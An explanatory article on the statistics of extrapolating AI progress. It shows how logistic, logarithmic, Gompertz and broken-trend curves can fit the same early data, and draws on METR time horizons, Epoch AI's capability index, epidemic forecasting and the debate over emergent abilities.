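# Telling plateaus, slow unbounded growth and sudden transitions apart from early data on AI progress

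## Three shapes of growth and how AI progress is measured

Extrapolation means extending a pattern in past measurements to cases that nobody has measured yet, usually later dates or larger machines. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on it. Researchers plot some measure of what AI systems can do, draw a curve through the points and extend it. But many curves pass through the same early points. Some level off at a fixed ceiling, some keep rising forever but more and more slowly, and some rise gently and then jump.

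Suppose an index of AI ability is 20, 25, 29, 33 and 37 in five successive years. Three different curves match all five values after rounding. The first is a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens towards a ceiling, with the ceiling set at 50. The second is a logarithm, which has no ceiling. The third follows the logarithm for eight years and gains an extra 30 points in the ninth.

| Curve (n = year) | Years 1–5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
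|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic: 50 / (1 + e^(0.74 − 0.36n)) | 20, 25, 29, 33, 37 | 40 | 43 | 47 | 50 |
| Logarithm: 20 + 35 ln((n + 5.5) / 6.5) | 20, 25, 29, 33, 37 | 40 | 43 | 50 | 68 |
| The same logarithm, plus 30 from year 9 | 20, 25, 29, 33, 37 | 40 | 43 | 80 | 98 |

Two more years of data would not help tell the curves apart. The logistic curve and the logarithm first differ in year 8, by one point (45 against 46), and ordinary measurement error would hide that difference. By year 20, however, the highest and lowest forecasts are 48 points apart.

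### The curves and their formulas

In the next table, y is the measured quantity, t is the variable on the horizontal axis, and the other letters are positive constants. A bounded curve approaches a fixed ceiling, and its plateau is the part where it has nearly stopped rising. An unbounded curve eventually passes any level, however slowly it grows.

| Shape | Formula | Plain example | Ceiling | Gain per step |
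|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | Share of households with a telephone, over the years | L | Grows until y = L/2, then shrinks |
| Power law with a ceiling | y = L − a·t^(−b) | Parcels a worker packs per hour, against weeks of practice | L | Shrinks throughout |
| Logarithm | y = a + b·ln t | Rounds in a knockout tournament, against number of players | None | Shrinks throughout |
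| Power law | y = a·t^b | Distance a dropped stone falls, against time (b = 2) | None | Shrinks if b < 1, grows if b > 1 |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(kt) | Savings at a fixed interest rate | None | Grows in proportion to y |
| Hyperbolic | y = a / (T − t) | Computing speed, if each doubling took half as long as the last | None; infinite at date T | Grows faster than any exponential as T nears |
| Step or broken curve | One formula before a threshold, another after it | Volume of water as it boils into steam, against temperature | Depends on the pieces | Changes abruptly at the threshold |

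Several of these shapes differ only in how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the rule that a capability A grows at the rate k·A^r. If r is 1, speed is proportional to level and growth is exponential. A familiar example is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares AI trends with Moore's law. If r is ½, the level grows as the square of time, which is a power law. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic.

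The logistic curve subtracts a crowding term from the exponential growth rate kA, giving kA − kA²/L. Crowding removes 1% of the growth when A is at 1% of the ceiling L, and half of it when A is at half the ceiling. The early part of a logistic curve therefore looks very much like an exponential.

Hyperbolic growth needs caution because its formula reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord retells a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast, because they are software, and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. After t years the speed is 4/(4 − t) times the original, which reaches infinity in year four. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. Like an exponential, a hyperbola may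 describe part of the growth well and fail near some limit. Some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if A grows at the rate A·ln A, it outruns every exponential but remains finite at all times. Ord shows that the same holds for any feedback loop whose cycle time cannot shrink below some minimum.

Breaks come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. A phase transition is an abrupt change in behaviour when a quantity such as model size or training time crosses a threshold. A trend break is a change in the level or slope of a trend over calendar time, whatever its cause. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, reported a trend break in November 2026 after an investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had begun to rise faster, without a jump on any one day. According to The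 Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

### Having a ceiling and slowing down

Whether growth is slowing down or speeding up is poor evidence of whether it has a ceiling. A logarithm slows from the start but has no ceiling. The one in the opening example passes 100 in year 59 and takes about eleven centuries to pass 200. A logistic curve has a ceiling, yet it speeds up until it reaches half that ceiling. This is its inflection point, after which growth slows. For anyone making plans, whether there is a ceiling may matter little, because a logistic curve that levels off at 10,000 grows far larger than this logarithm on any timescale a planner cares about.

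"Slowing" is ambiguous because progress can accelerate in absolute terms while its percentage growth rate falls. For example, suppose a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 has values of 100, 182, 308 and 471 in four successive years. The yearly gains rise from 82 to 126 to 163, while the yearly growth rate falls from 82% to 69% to 53%.

### Calendar time, computing power and training steps

The choice of horizontal axis matters as much as the formula. Forecasters usually plot progress against calendar time, the computing power used to train a model ("compute"), or training steps, the small successive updates by which a single model learns.

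On a hypothetical test, models gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The score is therefore a logarithmic function of compute, and each further point takes a larger increase in compute than the last. If developers raise compute tenfold every two years, the same scores plotted by date form a straight line that climbs 5 points a year. If one developer then builds a model with 1,000 times the compute in a single year, the scores plotted by date jump 30 points, but the scores plotted against compute stay on the same logarithmic curve, so this is a trend break without a phase transition.

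Changing the horizontal axis can also make a slowdown disappear. A quantity that grows as the square root of compute slows down when plotted against compute, but if compute doubles every eight months, the quantity doubles every sixteen, which is exponential growth in time. AI forecasters have faced a similar situation. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) estimates that training compute for the most impressive language models has grown by a factor of 10,000 or more since 2019, doubling every 6 to 10 months. Extending a smooth trend by date therefore requires an assumption, often unstated, about how much hardware developers will keep buying.

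The Anthropic case shows how a second axis can narrow down a cause. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the slope must have changed against training compute as well as against time. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

Training steps are the finest-grained of these axes. A skill may appear within a narrow band of steps in a single training run, and a chart of finished models by release date would show only that one model lacked it and its successor had it. (An all-or-nothing scoring rule can manufacture a similar jump on any axis.)

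### Four measures of progress

Prediction loss is the measure closest to training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. It assigns a probability to each candidate, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero. Lower loss is better, so the limit on progress is a floor rather than a ceiling. The floor is above zero because nobody could predict every word of a text. A scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data or compute, often includes a constant for this floor, called the irreducible loss.

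Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. It cannot exceed 100%, so every rising accuracy curve must eventually flatten, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. Accuracy also barely distinguishes weak models from very weak ones when the questions are too hard for both. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a sensor that responds to ability only within a certain range.

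The time horizon has no such ceiling. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks, had AI systems attempt the same tasks several times each, and fitted a curve for each system:

chance of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. At t = h the bracket is zero and the chance of success is exactly 50%. The researchers found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio is five, a system with a 100-minute horizon should succeed on 80% of attempts at 20-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at 500-minute tasks.

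The measure describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system works on them, which is usually much less. The 50% chance of success applies across tasks rather than to each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker that METR updates with new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

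The time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but any real set of tasks does. METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, and by May it described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the work in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kwa and colleagues point out that a system that could do everything human experts can, at the stated success rate, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone ever builds one, the curve must turn upwards towards a vertical line. The definition of time horizon may therefore build acceleration into the chart, whereas accuracy builds in a plateau.

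The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model with capability C should score σ(α · (C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α sets how sharply that benchmark separates models. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The units are arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not "15% more capable" than one at 130.

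The same gain in ECI can raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If ECI rose by a steady 10 points a year, that climb would take about three and a half years on WeirdML and 16 months on ARC-AGI. Scores on both would follow an S-curve even though ECI rose in a straight line.

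Both of these measures use logistic functions to relate success to difficulty. Because these functions don't relate ability to time, they don't build a ceiling into the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the release dates of AI systems play no part in estimating their horizons, so the growth over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. Epoch AI likewise leaves dates and compute out of its fit.

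### What a logarithmic scale does

Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line. If y = a·e^(kt), then ln y = ln a + kt, which rises by the same amount in every unit of time. For example, horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes have base-2 logarithms of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and a logarithmic curve becomes one when only the horizontal axis is.

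Kwa and colleagues used this property to measure the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of time horizon against release date. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The end points alone give a rough check. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a factor of 3,300, or nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years, which is one about every 193 days. This is somewhat shorter than the fitted doubling time because o3 lay above the long-run line.

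Logarithms also explain why the same progress can look steady on one chart and explosive on another. In the two formulas above, log h plays the same role for time horizon that C does for ECI, so a straight line in ECI and an exponential in time horizon can describe the same trend. This assumes that equal multiples of time horizon are equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian dispute that for METR's tasks, finding that the move from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

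### Fitting the past and predicting the future

A curve can fit past data perfectly and still give absurd forecasts. Exactly one fourth-degree polynomial passes through the five readings in the opening example, 20, 25, 29, 33 and 37. It predicts a sensible 40 in year 6, but then 40 again in year 7 and −13 by year 10. Its five adjustable constants let it fit all five points exactly, including their rounding errors.

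Kwa and colleagues cited this danger, overfitting, as a reason to use an exponential with only two constants. They had only 12 frontier models to fit, and the exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log time horizon. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's data and instead forecasts a plateau in the near future. It compares the competing curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between curve and observation. Citing the small number of models, it calculates this error on the same models used to fit the curves. A low error on those models shows that an S-shape is compatible with the data, but the three curves in the opening example were all compatible with the data there too.

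The usual way to guard against overfitting is to fit the curve to part of the data and score it on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian use five-fold cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used as the test. This shows when a formula fits noise, and it gave them better estimates of the horizons of existing systems. But each test fifth covers the same years as the rest of the data, and testing a forecast requires results from models released after the last one in the fit.

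## Why the start of a curve does not reveal its ceiling

Measurement error can hide the difference between a logistic curve and an exponential until the logistic curve is a sizeable part of the way to its ceiling.

### How a logistic curve leaves its exponential

Take the logistic curve y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))). Long before the inflection point at t = m, it almost coincides with the exponential E = L·e^(k(t − m)). Dividing the first by the second gives

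y / E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m))) = 1 − y/L

A logistic curve falls below the exponential it began as by a percentage equal to the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. The crowding term, which slows growth as the curve approaches the ceiling, has lowered its proportional growth rate by the same percentage. At 10% of the ceiling, for example, the curve is 10% below the exponential and its proportional growth rate is 10% below the exponential's.

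| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Current doubling time | Original doubling times left until inflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% longer | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% longer | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 11% longer | 3.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 25% longer | 2.0 |
| 33% | 33% | 50% longer | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | Twice as long | 0 |

Suppose a quantity doubles every 200 days at first. When it reaches 10% of its ceiling, it doubles every 222 days. Few people would notice that slowdown, but the inflection point is only about 630 days away.

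### How much noise hides the bend

In practice, forecasters don't know the original exponential and have to estimate it from the same readings. The exponential they fit grows slightly more slowly, which hides most of the shortfall. For example, suppose a logistic curve has a ceiling of 1,000 and six yearly readings are 3.9, 7.8, 15.4, 30.3, 58.8 and 111. The last reading is 11% below the original exponential, which would have reached 125. But an exponential that doubles every 12.4 months instead of every 12 comes within about 2.5% of all six readings. Four years after the last reading, the logistic curve reaches 667 and this exponential reaches about 1,700. After eight years, they reach 970 and about 25,000.

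The next table shows the same exercise with the last of the six readings at different shares of the ceiling. Noise is the typical random error in a reading (one standard deviation), as a percentage of that reading. The bend "stands out" if it is at least twice its standard error, a size that random error alone would rarely produce.

| Last reading, as share of ceiling | Largest gap to the best-fitting exponential | Highest noise at which the bend stands out | Standard error of the fitted ceiling at 1% noise |
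|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 24% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 13% |
| 33% | 7.6% | 6.4% | 7% |
| 50% | 11% | 9.9% | 4% |

With 5% noise, six readings are enough to detect the bend once the curve reaches somewhere between a fifth and a third of its ceiling. With 10% noise, they are barely enough at half the ceiling, where absolute growth is already at its fastest. Extra readings help slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many.

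The last column also understates the forecaster's uncertainty, because it assumes that the curve is known to be logistic and that only its three constants are unknown. Even with that assumption, a 1% error in each reading produces a 24% error in the ceiling if the readings stop at 11%.

### Identifiability

Identifiability concerns whether the available data could determine a parameter, such as a ceiling, at all. *Cotangent-lift inference of stochastic microbial dynamics* (2026) gives the formal definition: a parameter is identifiable if two different values of it can never produce the same probability distribution of observations. By that standard the ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable from very early data, provided the data are perfect. Three exact readings are enough. If the readings are equally spaced in time and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are their reciprocals, then

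1/L = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

The last three readings in the example above give a ceiling of exactly 1,000 before rounding. Rounding them to one decimal place gives about 1,020. If the third reading is 2% too low, the ceiling comes out at 582, and if it is 2% too high, at about 3,600. If it is 3% too high, there is no ceiling to estimate, because growth then appears to be speeding up.

Applied researchers therefore use a second, stricter standard, practical identifiability, which *Parameter identifiability and model selection for sigmoid population growth models* describes as whether a data set contains enough information for unique or sufficiently precise estimates. A ceiling can easily be formally identifiable without meeting this standard. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted logistic curves to simulated data from the early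 and middle stages of growth and found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling, although the parameters were formally identifiable. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reached a similar result for a simulated tumour, where measurements from the first five days determined the growth rate but not the maximum size.

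The reason is that early growth depends on the growth rate and hardly at all on whatever will eventually slow it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, separate the two by writing any S-shaped curve as

growth per unit of time = k · H(y) · y

Here H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L, which falls in a straight line as y grows, right from the start, so you could calculate from perfect early readings where it reaches zero. But a real process may have a different H.

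Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then declines. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until y reaches 0.5, half the lowest ceiling. No one could tell them apart even with infinitely many perfect readings below that level, so the ceiling fails the formal test here as well.

A population made up of different groups can behave in much the same way. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, with different immunity levels and incubation periods. The two epidemics produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged strongly. Total sales of a new technology are similarly hard to predict from early sales if its first users behave differently from everyone else, because early sales then provide no information about the people who will determine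 the total.

### A ceiling and no ceiling in one formula

Slow unbounded growth is also hard to tell from bounded growth. One family of curves contains both:

y = (x^k − 1) / k

In this formula, k is an exponent rather than a growth rate, and x could be, for instance, training compute as a multiple of some starting amount. If k is negative, x^k shrinks towards zero as x grows, and y approaches a ceiling of −1/k. If k is positive, y grows without limit. As k approaches zero, the formula turns into ln x, which is also unbounded. Zero is therefore the boundary between curves with a ceiling and curves without one, and k can vary continuously across it.

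The next table compares three of these curves, with the first and third stretched so that all three agree at x = 1 and x = 10.

| k | Ceiling | x = 1 | x = 3.16 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11.2 | 0 | 1.22 | 2.30 | 4.13 | 5.58 | 8.4 |
| 0 | None | 0 | 1.15 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | None | 0 | 1.09 | 2.30 | 5.20 | 8.85 | 26.5 |

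Within the first tenfold increase, the gap between the curves is widest near x = √10 (about 3.16), the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. There, each outer curve differs from the logarithm by about 3% of the range covered so far. At x = 1 million, the highest curve is more than three times as high as the lowest.

The curves diverge because their gains from successive tenfold increases in x follow different patterns. On the logarithm, every tenfold increase adds 2.30. With k = −0.1, each gain is 79% of the one before (2.30, 1.83, 1.45 and so on), and the sum of all of them is 11.2. With k = 0.1, each gain is 126% of the one before. Telling whether a curve has a ceiling requires comparing one gain with the next, but data that cover a single tenfold increase contain only one gain.

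Widening the range of x therefore helps far more than taking extra readings within the same range. Suppose each reading has an error of 3% of the first tenfold gain. Telling the bounded curve from the logarithm with some confidence (two standard errors) then takes about seven readings at each of x = 1, 3.16 and 10, or 21 in all. Three readings, one each at x = 1, 10 and 100, separate the curves better. But AI forecasters have to wait for a wider range. Kwa and colleagues estimated that training compute doubles every 6 to 10 months, and at that rate each further tenfold increase takes between 20 and 33 months.

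The bounded curve would take much longer to visibly level off. It reaches half its ceiling at about x = 1,000 and 90% of it at x = 10 billion.

### Simulated fits and the bias towards low ceilings

In the most systematic test of logistic forecasts, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the noise and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20%, with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates the result with 95% confidence and mentions 40,000 fits. The difference in confidence matters little, because if the errors follow a normal distribution, a 20% limit at 90% confidence is equivalent to a 24%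 limit at 95%.

The number of readings matters more. In the table above, six readings with 10% noise, taken up to half the ceiling, barely rule out an exponential, which has no ceiling. Estimating the ceiling to within 20% would take roughly 70 to 100 readings over the same stretch, if their errors are independent. A dozen data points are therefore too few for forecasters to rely on the rule of thumb.

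The rule also requires that the data cover half the curve, which nobody can check in advance without knowing the ceiling. Forecasters can only look at the fitted curve, and fitted curves tend to look half finished. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to the growing case count of a simulated epidemic. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one arrived, around day 20. Early estimates of the ceiling likewise tend towards twice the current level.

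Modis, who favours S-curves and by his own count has fitted at least 15,000 of them to historical data, gives much the same warning. He writes that with any program, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, which usually means weighting recent points heavily. He adds that the forecaster must use judgement, so two careful people could get different ceilings from the same data.

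Even after this correction, Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later. When two critics, Golden and Zantek, publicised the miss, Modis replied that 18% was within the error expected at 95% confidence. He is right about that, and one forecast cannot show that an error range is too narrow. But the miss was in the direction he had warned about and tried to correct for.

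A larger forecasting error appeared in a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020, described by Sandberg and colleagues. The paper used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that the COVID-19 pandemic would peak in late October 2020 and cause 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, provided that damping strengthens at least in proportion to the level reached. If damping is already strong at low levels, the estimate may be an upper bound instead. Their advice is sensible for anything that resembles an epidemic, but applying it to AI requires some view of what would slow AI progress, and the early data do not show what that would be.

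### Other S-shaped curves fit as well

The discussion of fitted ceilings so far has assumed that the true curve is logistic. Modis gives two reasons to believe this in a given case. One is a mechanism in which something that can multiply competes for a limited resource. The other is that the data closely follow a large section of an S-curve, which he thinks is enough on its own to infer logistic growth.

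The second ground is weak, as the mathematician William Feller had explained decades earlier. *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology* (Feller, 1940) examined the claim that good fits had confirmed the logistic as a law of growth. According to *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (Winley, 2011), Feller took S-shaped data from an experiment and compared the logistic with several other S-shaped functions picked at random, and the logistic ranked last by the usual measures of fit. Feller concluded that the logistic's fit to observed growth added no significant evidence for it beyond the plausibility of its derivation. Any flexible S-shaped formula will fit S-shaped data, so a good fit is little reason to prefer one over another.

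Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838, and Pearl and Reed, who later became known for a forecast of the American population, rediscovered it in 1920. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process* notes that the population of the United States followed a logistic closely from 1790 to 1920, although the assumptions behind the curve did not hold. Because of successes like this, people wrongly came to treat the curve as a universal law.

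The choice among S-shaped curves matters because they lead to different ceilings. The main alternative to the logistic is the Gompertz curve, y = L·exp(−a·e^(−bt)), which rises steeply early on and approaches its ceiling slowly. Winsor, in *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, saw no particular reason to expect it to fit a wider range of data than any other S-curve with three constants. But its inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) describes a broader family in which the inflection point comes at the fraction (q/(1 + q))^q of the ceiling. The logistic is the case q = 1, and as q grows the fraction approaches the Gompertz value.

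Suppose an index grows fastest when it stands at 40. A logistic curve then implies a ceiling of 80, a Gompertz curve implies 109, and the family member with q = 0.25, whose inflection point comes at 67% of the ceiling, implies 60. So even someone who knew the exact moment of inflection could not tell whether the index would rise by another 20 points or another 69. A standard error computed from the logistic fit alone omits this uncertainty about the curve's shape.

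### Spain's epidemic in March 2020

In an epidemic, the equivalent question is whether a slowdown in new infections will lead to a peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Predictability*, using Spanish data from the first wave of COVID-19. Their model adds confinement to a standard epidemic model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. Each infected person initially infects R₀ others, and confinement eventually reduces this number to R₀·p/(q + p). Active cases peak and then decline if the reduced number is below 1. If it is above 1, the epidemic keeps growing exponentially, only more slowly, until it runs out of people to infect.

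The case curve bends downwards in both situations, and the bend can be sharp. With the median values that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain, the formulas imply that cases at first doubled every 1.7 days and would later have doubled every 31 days. Growth would have slowed by a factor of 18, but confinement would never have produced a peak.

Using data up to 29 March, two weeks into the national lockdown, Castro and colleagues found a 26% chance that the measures then in force would bring about a peak and a 74% chance that they would only slow the spread. At one end of the 95% range the curve flattened, and at the other it kept growing exponentially. On 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and the peak came around 18 April. The peak does not show that the forecast was wrong, because an event with a 26% chance happens about one time in four, and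 the forecast assumed the measures in place before the government tightened them. Castro and colleagues think the stricter rules may have played an important role.

Noisy case counts were only part of the problem. Castro and colleagues also used their own model to generate noise-free data, with parameter values for which confinement fails. When they fitted the growth phase, the forecasts still diverged widely and included a 3% chance that confinement would succeed. This is consistent with the result that three perfect readings determine a logistic curve, because the fitting method still allowed for random errors of unknown size. Small differences in the estimated rates then grew exponentially in the forecast. Longer data series did not always narrow the range of forecasts.

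Fitting a logistic or Gompertz curve would have guaranteed a peak, because these curves always level off and cannot represent an epidemic that slows down but keeps growing. Some of the confidence in S-curve forecasts comes from this restriction, and the same applies when researchers fit a logistic curve to AI time horizons.

### When early data are enough

Early data can still be useful. Forecasters sometimes have very accurate measurements, a well-understood mechanism, a ceiling known from another source, or data from beyond the inflection point, and they can work out how much each of these helps.

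If the form of the curve is known, more precise readings improve the estimate of the ceiling, even without later ones. With noise of 0.1%, the six readings that stop at 11% of the ceiling would give the ceiling to within about 5% (two standard errors). Physical measurements can be that precise, but a benchmark of a few hundred questions is far less so. On a test with 400 questions, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, or 5% of the score.

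Knowing the mechanism can compensate for some noise. If the original growth rate were known from theory, the same six readings would reveal the bend with noise of up to 4.9% instead of 2.0%, because the fitted exponential could no longer adjust its growth rate to accommodate the bend. In a similar simulation, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings taken before its inflection point, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

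The simulation is weaker support than it looks. The method started by treating all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range, 1, is the correct answer. The noise was also larger than the first three readings. Individual estimates varied slightly more when the growth rate was known (a standard deviation of 0.19) than when it was not (0.14), and Sandberg and colleagues caution that a single trial is far more uncertain than the average of 500.

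Knowing the mathematical form of a slowdown can help more in estimating a ceiling than knowing the growth rate. A Gompertz curve's growth rate is b·ln(L/y), where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and b is a constant, so it halves as the curve climbs from 1% to 10% of its ceiling. A logistic curve's growth rate falls by only 9% over the same range. If a well-tested theory implied that a quantity followed a Gompertz curve, we could estimate its ceiling fairly well from early data. Without the theory we could not, because a power law's growth rate also halves whenever elapsed time doubles, and a power law has no ceiling. Such theories are rarer than the popularity of S-curves suggests. Royama (2021), in *Logistic Law of Population Growth*, calls even the classical logistic curve of ecology an empirical law without theoretical bases.

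Knowing the ceiling from independent evidence removes the largest uncertainty. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, and accuracy on a benchmark cannot exceed 100% (or slightly less, if some of the official answers are wrong). The remaining question is when growth will level off. Suppose accuracy is at 10% and follows a logistic curve toward 100% that at first doubled every year. It will reach 50% in 3.2 years and 90% in 6.3 years. If the true current level is 9% or 11%, those dates move by only about two months. But the dates also depend on the curve's shape. A Gompertz curve with the same level, ceiling and current growth rate takes 4.4 years to reach 50% and 11.4 years to reach 90%.

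According to a rule of thumb that Sandberg and colleagues take from an early paper on COVID-19, forecasts become reliable once a quantity has passed a third of its ceiling. They note that the paper badly underestimated the ceilings, and they would trust the rule only if the ceiling were known from independent evidence. Benchmark accuracy meets that condition, but the time horizon does not, and neither does prediction loss, whose irreducible part researchers have to estimate from the same curve.

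Data from beyond the inflection point help because the damping is then large enough to measure. Sandberg and colleagues describe how the readings are sensitive to the growth rate and hardly to the ceiling before the inflection point, while the reverse is true after it. If the six readings extend to two thirds of the ceiling, 1% noise leaves a standard error of 2.8% in the ceiling, and at four fifths it leaves 2%. Both figures again assume a logistic curve, whose second half mirrors its first. Other processes need not be symmetric, and Sandberg and colleagues plot curves that are identical up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights.

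Spain's epidemic remained hard to forecast even after its peak. When Castro and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 18 April, cases departed from the most likely forecast about two weeks later. With data up to 9 May, estimates of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months.

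## Whether a sudden transition can be seen coming

A sudden transition may leave no sign in early data, unlike a ceiling, which can leave a faint one. In the opening example, no analysis of the first eight years could reveal the third curve's jump in the ninth, so any warning would have to come from some other measurement.

People use "sudden" for phase transitions inside a model, for trend breaks, and for jumps that a scoring rule makes out of steady improvement. A finer score may give warning of that last kind of jump, but it can't reveal a decision that a company hasn't made yet.

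### Jumps made by the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute and then rose well above chance. On a simple arithmetic benchmark, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

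Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested. These models are now obsolete, but the argument about them still shapes how researchers try to predict new abilities.

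Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. If an answer counts only when all L of its parts are right, and each part is right with probability p, the chance of a correct answer is roughly p^L. Take a task with 20 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
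|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The middle column rises smoothly, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors in different parts of a model's answer are not independent, but the formula still reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

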